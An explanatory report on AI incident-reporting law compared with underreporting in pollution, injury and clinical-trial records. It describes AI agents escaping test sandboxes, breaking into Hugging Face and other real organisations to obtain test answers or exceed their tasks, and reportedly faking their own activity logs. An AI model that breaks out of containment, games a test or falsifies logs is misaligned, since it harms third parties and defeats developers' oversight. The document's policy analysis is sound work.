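California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has to fit one of four categories. The categories given here come from the copy of California's statute in AGORA. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

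| Event | What makes it reportable |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm results |
| A developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury results |
| A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | It happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

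The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

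The first three categories require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, these laws would not require the developer to report the theft unless someone was hurt. A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, can qualify only under the fourth category, and only if it involves deception.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The first prominent test of this definition came within seven months. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, detected an intruder in its systems and shut it out. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to autonomous AI agents. They had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement but did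 not know whose model was behind it.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing how good they were at hacking, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet, and had switched off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks. The agents broke in to get the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face stopped them on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its testing.

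Nobody was killed or injured, which rules out the two categories that require bodily harm, and the damage was far from catastrophic, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined its conditions later that month in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

Arnold and Llerena thought the deception condition could be argued either way. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating the developer. But they may have just been using every means they could find to complete a task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. An investigation published in late August by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, provided better evidence. According to the San Francisco news site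 Mission Local, the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That comes close to what the statute describes, so the condition now looks easier to meet than when Arnold and Llerena wrote.

The breach happened during an evaluation, but the statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI's test was supposed to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company, so they think the breach arguably meets this condition too. KQED, however, reported that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better, but a company could adopt KQED's in good faith and not report such a breach. The wording also gives developers a reason to describe their tests broadly. If a company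 says a test explores anything a model might do to get around its restrictions, almost any deception during the test counts as behaviour the test was designed to elicit.

Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. Agents that can hack on their own could do more damage than agents that cannot, but the same is true of most improvements in AI. The break-in caused no injuries and limited financial harm, far less than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. One could reasonably argue that it still met the condition, because it involved two of the statute's three routes to catastrophe, unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control, though not on a catastrophic scale. The statute does not specify how large an increase in risk is material, or compared with what, so a company and a regulator could disagree about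 this indefinitely.

An incident must meet all three of these conditions, so the category is narrower than any one condition would make it. Suppose a company's lawyers think each condition is 70% likely to be met. If the three judgements are independent, the chance that the incident is reportable is about 34%, so the lawyers can advise against reporting even though they think each condition is probably met.

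Arnold and Llerena also object that the conditions are circular. Outsiders often need the details of an incident to tell whether an agent was deceptive or whether its behaviour points to a larger danger. A report is supposed to provide those details, but the law requires one only after the developer has settled these questions. The faked logs, for example, became public through an investigation that OpenAI had agreed to, not through any legally required report.

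### How the state and OpenAI responded

California officials agreed that the law did not apply. At an August 10 hearing of the state Assembly's privacy committee, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

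That is sensible as a general principle. If a criminal steals an AI company's payroll data with a phishing email, a report of the theft would add nothing useful to the state's AI incident inventory. But in this case the AI systems carried out the attack without anyone telling them to, and a legislature could easily write a rule that separates the two kinds of breach. Mission Local reports that the law also failed to cover later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta, whose systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations, and an incident in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

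Governor Newsom's office told critics that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The statute requires a yearly review, starting by January 1, 2027, but only of the definitions that determine which models and developers it covers, not of the definition of a critical safety incident. The state has one other way to learn about such events. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must regularly send it summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The breach could appear in one of these summaries if OpenAI's assessment treats it as relevant.

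State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong. He later told Mission Local that his earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the breach.

On August 21, OpenAI proposed that California extend the law to models still in training or under evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The company had not supported the law until after Newsom signed it.

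Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, objected that the change would help OpenAI against its competitors. In an interview for *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he argued that large companies can absorb the cost of extra staff and monitoring, while smaller ones may fall behind. He also thought the protections might be necessary anyway. His objection applies more to compulsory monitoring than to wider reporting, because a company that already knows about a break-in can describe it in an afternoon, whereas watching every training run requires engineers and computing power.

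### The European definition

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is much broader than the American one. A single death is enough, even without evidence that a developer lost control of the model, and a hiring system that illegally discriminates can qualify without injuring anyone. But some harm must still have occurred, so the definition leaves out most near misses.

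The system need only lead to the harm "directly or indirectly", which would cover a patient who suffers because a doctor trusted an AI system's wrong reading of a scan. A provider of a high-risk system must report once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, so it cannot wait for proof. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider becoming aware of the incident. California's law does not specify how certain a developer must be that its model caused an injury.

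Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can also sign an EU code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI signed it in 2025. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if no one was injured, and it names cyberattacks as an example. This may be why OpenAI notified the EU authorities about a breach that it did not have to report in California.

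### Wide or narrow thresholds

A threshold based on severe harm produces reports when the government needs them least. Officials will hear about a model that contributes to 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage long before a 15-day deadline expires. Arnold and Llerena make this point, and it is mostly right, although a report can still reveal the cause of a known disaster. Hugging Face, for example, knew that AI agents had attacked it but didn't know for days whose they were. Reports of near misses are more valuable because they give warning of a danger while there is still time to act on it.

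The main arguments for a narrow rule are cost and volume. The PFAS figures suggest that a wider rule need not have a large direct cost. At $5,300 each, 1,000 extra AI incident reports would cost $5.3 million, which is little for companies that train models on this scale. A strange event inside an AI system may take far longer to investigate than a chemical mixture, which could make the true cost several times higher but still modest. Officials' time to read the reports is probably the tighter limit. An agency that receives 1,000 reports about trivial misbehaviour may overlook the few serious ones.

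No one knows how many near misses a wider rule would bring in. When the EPA proposed lowering its reporting threshold for lead, which it cut to 100 pounds in 2001, Mercatus Center's *TRI Reporting of Lead and Lead Compounds* objected that the agency had not estimated how much of the lead released each possible threshold would capture. It is fair to ask a regulator for such an estimate. For AI incidents, however, developers hold most of the evidence needed to make one, so a legislature that waits for the estimate before widening the rule may never get it.

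Arnold and Llerena propose that developers send short reports about a wide range of events, and that the state save its more demanding requirements for a narrow range of serious ones. Developers could send most reports periodically, since few incidents need a response within hours. The toxics inventory has long had a similar short form for plants with small amounts of a chemical, which names the chemical but gives no figures for releases. The EPA didn't allow this form for its most worrying chemicals because it was "virtually useless for communities" that wanted to assess their risk. California's incident reports could have the same weakness, because they need only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and a note on whether it involved internal use of the model. If California required reports on more events but kept this form, the state could count incidents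 without understanding many of them.

The type of trigger for a report matters as much as how many events it covers. OpenAI's proposed definition may fit the July breach too closely, since it would miss a model that disables its developer's monitoring but never touches another organisation. Arnold and Llerena would include events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or that demonstrate a failure of safety or security. Their rule would cover far more, but someone at the company would have to decide that an event was unexpected, and an engineer who has watched models misbehave all year may no longer find much surprising. Some of the additional events would then go unreported because nobody recognised them. Staff would overlook fewer events if they could check the trigger against a log, such as a model reaching a computer it had no permission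 to use, but that trigger would miss dangerous behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

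## Events nobody measures or recognises as reportable

A company can fail to report an event without meaning to hide it. Sometimes nobody there measured or noticed it. At other times people know what happened but don't realise that the law requires a report.

### How plants estimate leaks

To measure the pollution from a smokestack, staff can put an instrument inside it for several hours. Leaks are much harder. A chemical plant, or a coke plant that bakes coal into fuel for steelmaking, may have miles of pipes and thousands of valves and fittings, and any of them can leak. Lisa Song, an investigative journalist, explains that the EPA therefore lets plants estimate their leaks with emission factors, standard figures for what a certain process or piece of equipment releases. The plant multiplies the factor by the amount of equipment or activity:

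emissions = emission factor × number of units

If the factor for a valve is 2 pounds a year, a plant with 1,000 valves reports 2,000 pounds, whether or not anyone has looked at the valves.

The EPA began compiling these factors to track pollution over large areas, and individual plants later used them for their own reports. Many are based on only a few measurements, and using them means assuming that the same process always leaks at about the same rate.

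Leaks are often much more uneven than that. Suppose that 990 of a plant's 1,000 valves leak 1 pound a year each, while 10 faulty ones leak 1,000 pounds each. The plant releases 10,990 pounds a year, and 91% of it comes from 1% of the valves. An engineer who tests 50 such valves to calculate a factor has about a 60% chance of finding no faulty ones. The factor will then be 1 pound per valve, and the plant will report 1,000 pounds, less than a tenth of what it releases. If the sample includes one faulty valve, the factor will be about 21 pounds, and the plant will report almost twice its true emissions. So a factor based on a small sample is more likely to be too low than too high, even if the engineer is careful and the plant follows the instructions exactly. A badly maintained plant will also have a larger share of faulty valves than the engineer's sample.

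The EPA has long known about these problems. Song reports that it rates many of its factors for coke ovens as "poor" or "below average". According to the news organisation ProPublica, the agency's inspector general found in 2006 that emission factors had "significantly underestimated" pollution from several industries. The EPA has since warned that many factors should "only be used as a last resort", but plants may still use them in their reports.

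Another method is to add up how much of a chemical comes into the plant, subtract what leaves in products and waste, and assume the rest escaped. This works when most of the chemical escapes. In an example from the National Academies' *Accuracy of Toxic Chemical Release Estimates*, a lock manufacturer buys 30,000 pounds of solvent to clean its locks and sends 2,000 pounds away as waste, so about 28,000 pounds must have evaporated. If the purchase records are wrong by 1%, the estimate is off by only 300 pounds.

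The same method cannot detect a small leak at a large plant. The National Academies also describe a plant that made 5 million pounds of ethylene a day. Its records balanced to within 1%, but that still left 50,000 pounds a day unexplained. Monitoring confirmed that its actual emissions were about 191 pounds a day. For two other plants taken together, the subtraction gave emissions of minus 189,000 pounds.

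### Air monitors at the boundaries of 20 plants

By 2023 the EPA could check some of these estimates. It had required 20 industrial plants to install temporary air monitors along their boundaries: 11 large chemical plants, five coke plants, and four iron and steel mills. It also put the plants' own emissions estimates into software that uses wind patterns and other data to calculate how much of each chemical should be in the air at the boundary.

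The results Song compiled allowed 37 comparisons between a measured level and a calculated one, and the measured level was higher in 36. At a Dow plant in Plaquemine, Louisiana, the carcinogens vinyl chloride and ethylene dichloride were at 156 and 1,033 times their calculated levels. Benzene at a coke plant in Clairton, Pennsylvania, was at 37 times its calculated level. Half of the 20 plants would have exceeded the limits the EPA later adopted.

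A measured level 156 times the calculated one doesn't prove that the plant emitted 156 times what it reported. The software may have miscalculated how the gas spreads, and some of the gas may have come from elsewhere, since the Dow plant is in a cluster of industrial sites. Pollution from other sources can only raise a reading, so some measured levels would exceed the calculated ones even if every plant estimated its emissions perfectly.

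But background pollution can't explain the largest gaps. At Clairton, the calculated benzene level was already higher than the usual level in outdoor air, so background could account for less than 1/37 of the measured level. Unless the software was consistently biased, its errors should have made some calculated levels too high and others too low. The most likely explanation for most of the gap is that the plants underestimated their emissions. Permanent monitors at oil refineries had already shown that many released more benzene than they had estimated.

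These results don't apply to every plant in the country, because the EPA was preparing stricter rules for these industries and did not choose the plants at random. Experts also expect estimates to be worst at plants with many pipes, valves and tanks. Estimates may be quite good for a plant that releases almost everything through one smokestack.

Cary Secrest, who inspected industrial plants for 20 years, including for the EPA, told Song, "I don't think that companies are deliberately trying to underestimate emissions." He thinks companies cannot produce accurate figures without measurements. Secrest now works for a company that measures pollution, so he has a commercial interest in that view, but the arithmetic of leaks supports it. The EPA acknowledged the discrepancy and told Song that "we have not determined the cause".

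Mistakes can also make reported emissions too high. Boeing's plant in Portland, Oregon, reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2015 and 5,556 pounds in 2017. ProPublica found that Boeing had started counting the chromium in the materials it bought, although most of it ended up on aircraft or in pollution filters. EPA staff had asked about the figures, and the plant had said they were accurate.

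ProPublica also tried to contact the 200 plants whose reported emissions seemed to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 that replied, 29% said their figures contained errors. Plants with the most alarming figures are more likely to have overstated their emissions, and companies are more willing to correct errors that make them look worse than they are, so these replies don't show that overestimates are as common as underestimates.

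### Injuries that workers never mention

Employers usually learn about an injury because the worker tells them. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 American studies of how often workers don't report. In the studies that covered reporting to management, the share of injured workers who had not told management ranged from 20% among carpenter apprentices to 74% among cleaning workers in Northern California. It was 51% among surgeons in training who had pricked themselves with a needle.

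This range is wide partly because the studies asked about different things. The apprentices' study covered any work-related injury or illness, while the cleaners' covered symptoms from chemicals, such as coughs, itchy eyes and headaches. An employer doesn't have to log a cough that needs no treatment and no change in the person's work, so 74% is not the share of reportable cases missing from the log.

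Workers report serious injuries more often, but far from always. In Biddle's 2003 study, which the review includes, 68% of Michigan workers whose doctors had identified work-related pain did not file a compensation claim. The share was 45% among those who lost time at work and 27% among those who missed more than seven days in a row. Some workers who didn't file may still have told their employer, so these figures probably overstate how many injuries employers never heard about.

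Workers said they kept quiet because they feared the consequences, found the process too much trouble, didn't know how to report an injury, or thought pain was part of the job. Fear depends partly on how managers treat people who speak up, so an employer may be unaware of an injury because its own behaviour discouraged the worker from mentioning it.

### Companies that don't know they have to report

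Peach estimated that at least 36% of the facilities required to report were missing from the 1988 toxics inventory, and officials in some states put their own figure well above 50%. Ignorance of the law may explain some of these omissions. Peach told the Senate that many facilities "are unaware of, or are ignoring, these requirements".

Peach did not estimate how many nonreporters were unaware of the law and how many were ignoring it. Ignorance is plausible, because the law was only two years old in 1988. The EPA would have had trouble finding out, because it could not question companies it had not identified. By March 1990 its regional offices had identified 403 nonreporters, about 4% of the 10,000 or more that probably existed.

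EPA officials blamed confusing trade names for some incomplete reports, but such names could also keep a whole facility out of the inventory. A factory that uses five listed chemicals and fails to recognise one still files four reports, while a factory that uses only one and fails to recognise it files none.

A large share of required reports can be missing even when the law behind them is decades old. Many employers must send OSHA a yearly summary of their injury logs. GAO, the congressional auditor, estimated that about 451,000 workplaces were subject to the requirement for 2016, but employers sent summaries for only 35% of them. By 2018 the share had risen to 46%, perhaps because more employers had learned about the requirement, or because some who already knew about it had become more worried about enforcement.

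### What employers get wrong in their injury logs

Interviews with the people who keep injury logs provide better evidence about misunderstandings. Wuellner and Bonauto interviewed record keepers at 110 workplaces in Washington State (*Exploring the Relationship Between Employer Recordkeeping and Underreporting in the BLS Survey*, 2014). The Bureau of Labor Statistics then paid for larger telephone surveys in four states, including Washington, whose results are in *SOII Undercount Research* (Wuellner, Bonauto and colleagues, 2014). A national survey followed in 2015 (Rogers, *The Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses Respondent Follow-Up Survey*, 2020). All the workplaces had taken part in the official injury survey, so they had been required to keep a log for that year.

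| | Washington interviews, 2011 | Washington telephone survey, 2013–14 | National survey, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 110 | 701 | 1,852 |
| Kept a log | 88% | 43% | 43% |
| Used OSHA's definition of a reportable case (among those with a log) | 51% | 28% | – |
| Would record temporary workers' injuries (among those that used such workers) | 36% | 23% | 37% |

The first group had a much higher rate of log-keeping mainly because it included more large workplaces. In the national survey, 85% of large workplaces kept a log, compared with 41% of small ones. The overall rate was 43% because most workplaces are small. But large workplaces each employ more people and have more injuries, so the share of injuries that happen at workplaces without a log is probably well below the share of workplaces without one. Employers without a log can also answer the survey from other records. In the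 national survey, 63% of workplaces used their company's injury records and 43% used compensation records, and some used both.

Workplaces that log injuries can use the wrong definition of what to record. Almost two thirds of the Washington workplaces that kept a log recorded only compensation claims. A worker's broken arm belongs in the log even if the worker pays for treatment with private health insurance and there is no claim. Only 61% of workplaces in the national survey knew this.

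Employers are also confused about who must log temporary workers' injuries. If a warehouse hires someone through an agency and supervises the work, the warehouse has to log any injury. Gunter reports that many employers in all four states did not do so. Employers often told Wuellner and Bonauto that this was the agency's job, because the agency handles the compensation claim. The agency doesn't have to log the injury, so the injury may never be logged.

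Employers can also miscount days away from work. Rogers describes a worker who sprains an ankle on Friday. The doctor prescribes two days off, and the worker, who wasn't due to work that weekend, is back on Monday. OSHA counts calendar days, so this is an injury with two days away from work. In all, 56% of workplaces knew that they should record the injury, and only about a fifth got the whole answer right. An employer who counts shifts will record no days away. The injury may still appear in the total, but the government never learns who was hurt or how, because the survey collects those details only for injuries with days away from work. Gunter notes that such mistakes may also explain some of the cases that seem to be missing when researchers match the survey to compensation claims.

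Employers also record injuries that don't belong in the log. They should leave out an injury if an X-ray finds nothing broken and the worker needs no treatment, but only 17% of Washington workplaces knew that. *Piecing the Puzzle* (Wuellner, Adams and colleagues, 2017) summarises the Washington research as showing that employers may report too many minor cases and too few with days away from work. These mistakes partly cancel out in the total but not in the count of serious injuries.

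### Whether knowing the rules makes a log complete

Only 11 of the 110 workplaces Wuellner and Bonauto studied followed all four of the rules they checked. Workplaces whose survey answers included every eligible compensation claim followed the rules no better than those that had missed at least one. The following table, calculated from the study's data, suggests why.

| What the record keeper logs | Workplaces | Missed at least one claim |
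|---|---|---|
| Injuries that meet OSHA's definition | 49 | 19 (39%) |
| Injuries that lead to a compensation claim | 23 | 11 (48%) |
| Injuries that lead to a medical visit | 18 | 2 (11%) |
| Every injury reported to the company | 7 | 4 (57%) |
| Nothing, because there is no log | 13 | 6 (46%) |

Logging every injury that sends someone to a doctor breaks the rules but leaves out few serious injuries. Employers who logged compensation claims should have missed none, because the test was whether their claims appeared in the survey, yet almost half missed some. Wuellner and Bonauto suspect that some of these employers had no organised records and gathered whatever data they could find when the survey form arrived. The groups are small, and the researchers deliberately included workplaces with and without missing claims, so the percentages don't show how common missing claims are in the state.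 Only 42% of the workplaces they contacted gave an interview, and those with the worst records may have been the least willing.

Getting the information to the record keeper seemed to matter more than knowing the definition. Of the workplaces that had missed a claim, 71% ran several shifts, compared with 43% of the others. Someone hurt on a night shift may have to report it to a record keeper who works only during the day. Workplaces that missed claims were also more likely to use injury figures to judge the performance of supervisors or the record keeper (33% against 13%), which gives people a reason to leave out injuries they know about.

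Part of the difference between shifts may come from how the study defined a bad reporter. A workplace with more injuries has more chances to miss one. If every workplace had a 90% chance of reporting each claim, one with two claims would have a 19% chance of missing at least one, while one with 15 claims would have a 79% chance. Workplaces with several shifts may have had more injuries. The study was too small to separate these explanations, so better communication between shifts is a promising but unproven remedy.

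### What AI developers notice about their own models

An AI developer can report only the incidents that its monitoring catches or that someone else tells it about. Hugging Face, for example, had stopped OpenAI's agents before OpenAI knew they had broken in. AI developers have one advantage over chemical plants in that their tests often leave a transcript of what the model did, though someone still has to read it.

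On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic began to review the transcripts of its own hacking tests (Alspach, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, 2026). It reviewed more than 141,000 and found that three models had accessed or interacted with the systems of three real organisations (Xinhua, *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, its partner in the tests, had left them connected. Alspach reports that one model accessed a live database. Another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen data.

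Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, reports that the company found all three incidents in a retrospective review, which it began in response to OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic encourages other AI companies to conduct similar reviews. Two of the three organisations did not know that anyone had accessed their systems until Anthropic told them, so those two incidents might never have come to light without the review. The third organisation may have noticed something itself, in which case that incident could have emerged another way.

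The evidence about Meta is weaker. The Next Web reports that Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days of OpenAI's disclosure. The timing makes it likely that Meta had also reviewed old tests, but it could have found the incident earlier and waited until then to announce it.

Incidents like these are easy to miss even when the transcripts exist. The models' task was to break into computers, so a transcript of a model breaking into a real company could look much like a successful test. The incidents were also rare, with three among 141,000 transcripts. If each incident took up a single transcript, someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any.

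A review can also miss incidents of a kind it wasn't designed to find. Anthropic's review covered cybersecurity tests, so there was no reason to include the May test in which one of its models submitted real visa applications. The model did it again in August, which suggests nobody had noticed the first time. Other developers that haven't reviewed their old transcripts may have had similar incidents without knowing it.

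In October 2026 OpenAI said that it now monitors the training and testing of its most capable models. Such monitoring could catch an incident while it is happening, when a report is most useful. But the monitors still have to recognise the incident, which is difficult if the dangerous behaviour looks like the task the model was supposed to do.

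## Why a company that knows it should report may not

A company that has noticed an event and understood that the law covers it may still have reason not to report it. Reporting can lead to lost customers, lost contracts or a lawsuit, while staying silent may have no consequences if nobody finds out.

### When reporting pays

Ignoring the effort of filing, a company gains by reporting only if

loss from disclosure < chance of being found out × (fine + loss from disclosure)

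The right side is the average loss from staying silent. It includes the loss from disclosure because a company that gets caught suffers the bad publicity anyway and also pays a fine.

Suppose disclosing an incident would cost an AI developer $5 million, the fine for hiding it is $1 million (the most California can charge per violation of SB 53) and the chance of being found out is 10%. Silence then costs 10% of $6 million on average, or $600,000, so the company saves $4.4 million by saying nothing. Reporting starts to pay when the fine exceeds

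loss from disclosure × (1 − chance) / chance

| Chance of being found out | Fine above which reporting pays |
|---|---|
| 10% | $45 million |
| 25% | $15 million |
| 50% | $5 million |
| 75% | $1.7 million |
| 83% | $1 million |

If the fine stays at $1 million, then, the chance of discovery has to pass 83%.

The formula draws on the economics of self-reporting, in particular Arun Malik's *Self-Reporting and the Design of Policies for Regulating Stochastic Pollution* (1993) and Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Kaplow and Shavell propose charging offenders who confess about as much as silent offenders pay on average. If silence carries a 10% chance of a $1 million fine, someone who confesses would pay just under $100,000. That works when the fine is the only cost. In the example above, the company that reports already pays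 no fine, and a regulator can't stop its customers from leaving.

Publicity may also hurt a company more when someone else reveals the incident than when the company reports it. If it is three times as damaging, the developer in the example should report once the chance of discovery passes 31%. So a reputation for honesty can partly substitute for a fine, at least for companies that have such a reputation.

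Many companies report without calculating whether it benefits them, because they always have or because they think it is right. If a company doesn't report an incident, its employees may still reveal it. If 50 people know about an incident and each has an independent 2% chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one does is 64%. With 89 people, it is just over 83%. Employees don't decide independently, but a secret known to many people is harder to keep than a company's lawyers might assume.

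### Missing trial results

Clinical trials offer the clearest test of whether organisations file reports they know they owe. The sponsor itself has usually registered the trial, the law sets a deadline for reporting results, and anyone can check ClinicalTrials.gov for them.

Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, used an algorithm to pick out 13,327 trials that the 2007 law probably covered and that had ended between January 2008 and August 2012. Only 13.4% reported results within 12 months, and 38.3% had done so by late September 2013. But a check of a sample suggested that 45% of the industry-funded trials the algorithm picked out, and 6% to 9% of the rest, did not have to report. Removing these would leave about 9,000 trials. Even if all the on-time reports came from those trials, only about 20% of them would have met the deadline.

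*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found 4,209 trials that were due to report results under the 2017 Final Rule by September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9%) and late for 964. They had submitted nothing for the other 1,523, some of which had only recently fallen due. The on-time share had not improved since July 2018. It was far higher than in the earlier study, but the studies chose their trials differently, so the size of the improvement between the two is uncertain.

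At first sight, the formula predicts the opposite. If everyone can see that a report is missing, the chance of being found out is close to 100%, and even a tiny fine should make reporting worthwhile. But what people can see is that the results are missing, which doesn't tell them what the results are. A sponsor with a disappointing drug can therefore keep its secret in full view. For trials the formula needs two separate chances:

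loss from disclosure < chance of a fine × fine + chance that the results come out × loss from disclosure

DeVito and colleagues think poor compliance probably results from a lack of enforcement, which would make the first term on the right almost zero. If the results never become public some other way, the second term is zero too.

Sponsors' behaviour doesn't quite fit deliberate concealment, however. DeVito and colleagues found that the median time from primary completion to submission was 424 days, only 59 days past the deadline. A sponsor that wanted to bury a bad result would be unlikely to post it two months late. When results are missing from the register, the sponsor may still have published them in a journal. FDAAA TrialsTracker counts such trials as overdue because the law requires the register's own format and because journal articles tend to leave out more, especially about safety.

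Companies also had about three times the odds of reporting on time as sponsors outside both industry and the US government, such as universities and hospitals, even though companies have more money at stake in the results. Sponsors running many trials had almost 12 times the odds of small sponsors, so if small sponsors reported 25% of their trials on time, large ones would report about 80%. Anderson and colleagues had also found that industry-funded trials met the law's requirements more often than trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, a government agency.

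The most likely explanation is that a large sponsor has staff whose job is to post results, while at a small hospital the task falls to a researcher who has moved on to another study. The formula did not include this effort of filing. Companies also need the FDA's approval for their next drug, so annoying the agency may hurt them more than any fine would. Some missing results may still have been concealed, but a regulator who assumed they all were would misunderstand a large part of the problem.

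### Who pays for an honest injury log

So far we have treated the company as a single decision-maker, but the person who decides whether to record an injury may suffer a loss that would barely affect the company as a whole.

GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009) collected the views of researchers, unions, officials and employers on what distorts injury logs. Workers may keep quiet about an injury because they fear losing their jobs or a reward for a low injury rate. Employers may leave an injury out because recording it could raise their workers' compensation costs or hurt their chances of winning a contract.

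Bonuses for avoiding recorded injuries can make workers who report them unpopular. Suppose each member of a crew of 20 gets $200 for every month without a recorded injury. A worker who reports a sprained wrist costs the other 19 a total of $3,800, and they all know who reported it. The bonus was presumably meant to make people more careful, and it may do that too, but the company can't tell from the log whether a drop in recorded injuries means fewer injuries or less reporting.

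Doctors and nurses also come under pressure to keep injuries off the log. Employers must record an injury that needs medical treatment beyond first aid, so whether an injury is recorded can depend on how it is treated. If a nurse closes a cut with an adhesive strip when it needs stitches, the injury may never enter the log. GAO surveyed a random sample of 1,187 occupational health practitioners from a population of 4,048. From the replies, it estimated that more than a third of practitioners had come under pressure from employers or workers to undertreat an injury so that it would not have to be recorded, with a margin of error of at most seven percentage points.

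This is strong evidence that the pressure is common, but it doesn't show how many injuries go unrecorded as a result. A practitioner who felt pressure once and refused counts the same as one who gives in every week. Some of the workers who asked for less treatment may simply not have wanted stitches.

A company that fails to report an injury is unlikely to be caught. OSHA carried out 39,323 inspections in the 2007 fiscal year, when the United States had about 8.6 million private workplaces. Some states run their own inspections, but even if OSHA had been responsible for only half of those workplaces, it would have made one inspection for every 109. Dangerous workplaces are more likely to be inspected, but an inspector may still not notice that an entry is missing. If the chance of discovery is 1%, the fine has to be 99 times what an employer loses by recording an injury before recording it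 makes financial sense. If recording one injury costs the employer $10,000 in higher premiums, the fine would have to be $990,000.

Reporting injuries honestly can also lead to an inspection. OSHA used employers' reported injury rates to choose which workplaces to inspect. That makes sense if the reports are accurate, but if some employers underreport, it sends inspectors to the ones that told the truth. A workplace with a high injury rate therefore has a reason to underreport even if nobody there cares about bonuses or contracts.

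### Scandals and publicity

Research on greenhouse gas emissions suggests that companies in the public eye can report less carefully than others, even though more people are watching them.

Gipper, Sampson and Shi, who found companies rewriting their past emissions after mergers, also studied what companies report after a climate scandal, such as a leaked document or being named a major polluter. They found that companies were more likely to understate their emissions in the four years after such a scandal, according to the Foster School of Business' *After Climate Scandals, Some Companies Don’t Fix Emissions—They Fix the Numbers*. Reported emissions fell furthest, relative to benchmarks, after severe scandals that the national and international press covered.

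A fall in reported emissions could be real, so the researchers checked whether the companies had done anything to cause it. They found no general increase in spending on pollution controls or in sales of dirty plants. A few companies did take such steps, and those companies did not underreport. Manipulation is therefore the more convincing explanation, although a company could have cut emissions in ways these measures miss, such as running a plant for fewer hours. Companies hired more outside firms to verify their figures after a scandal, but this reduced the underreporting only where the board actively oversaw management.

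These companies mostly reported voluntarily. Zhang's *Carbon Emission Underreporting* compares reports that companies filed with the EPA against satellite data. Companies were more likely to underreport if they were more visible to the public, faced more pressure from shareholders to become greener, or had to pay for their emissions through a trading scheme. They were less likely to underreport if their directors monitored them closely. Satellites, like monitors at a factory fence, can pick up gas from other sources, so individual comparisons may be wrong. But it isn't obvious why that error would be worse for well-known companies.

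Publicity raises both the chance that a company is found out and the loss it suffers from disclosure. If that loss rises from $5 million to $20 million while the fine stays at $1 million, the formula shows that the chance of discovery needed to make reporting worthwhile rises from 83% to 95%. Publicity therefore helps only if it makes the truth much harder to hide. When people read a company's emissions figure and complain about it, they increase the loss from reporting a high figure but don't make a false one more likely to be discovered.

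### The Medicare breach and the German website

Two incidents at OpenAI show how a company can delay telling anyone while it decides what to say, though OpenAI did not clearly break a reporting law in either case. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover the German incident. It probably did not cover the Australian one either, because nobody was hurt and there are no reports that the agent deceived OpenAI when it broke into a government server.

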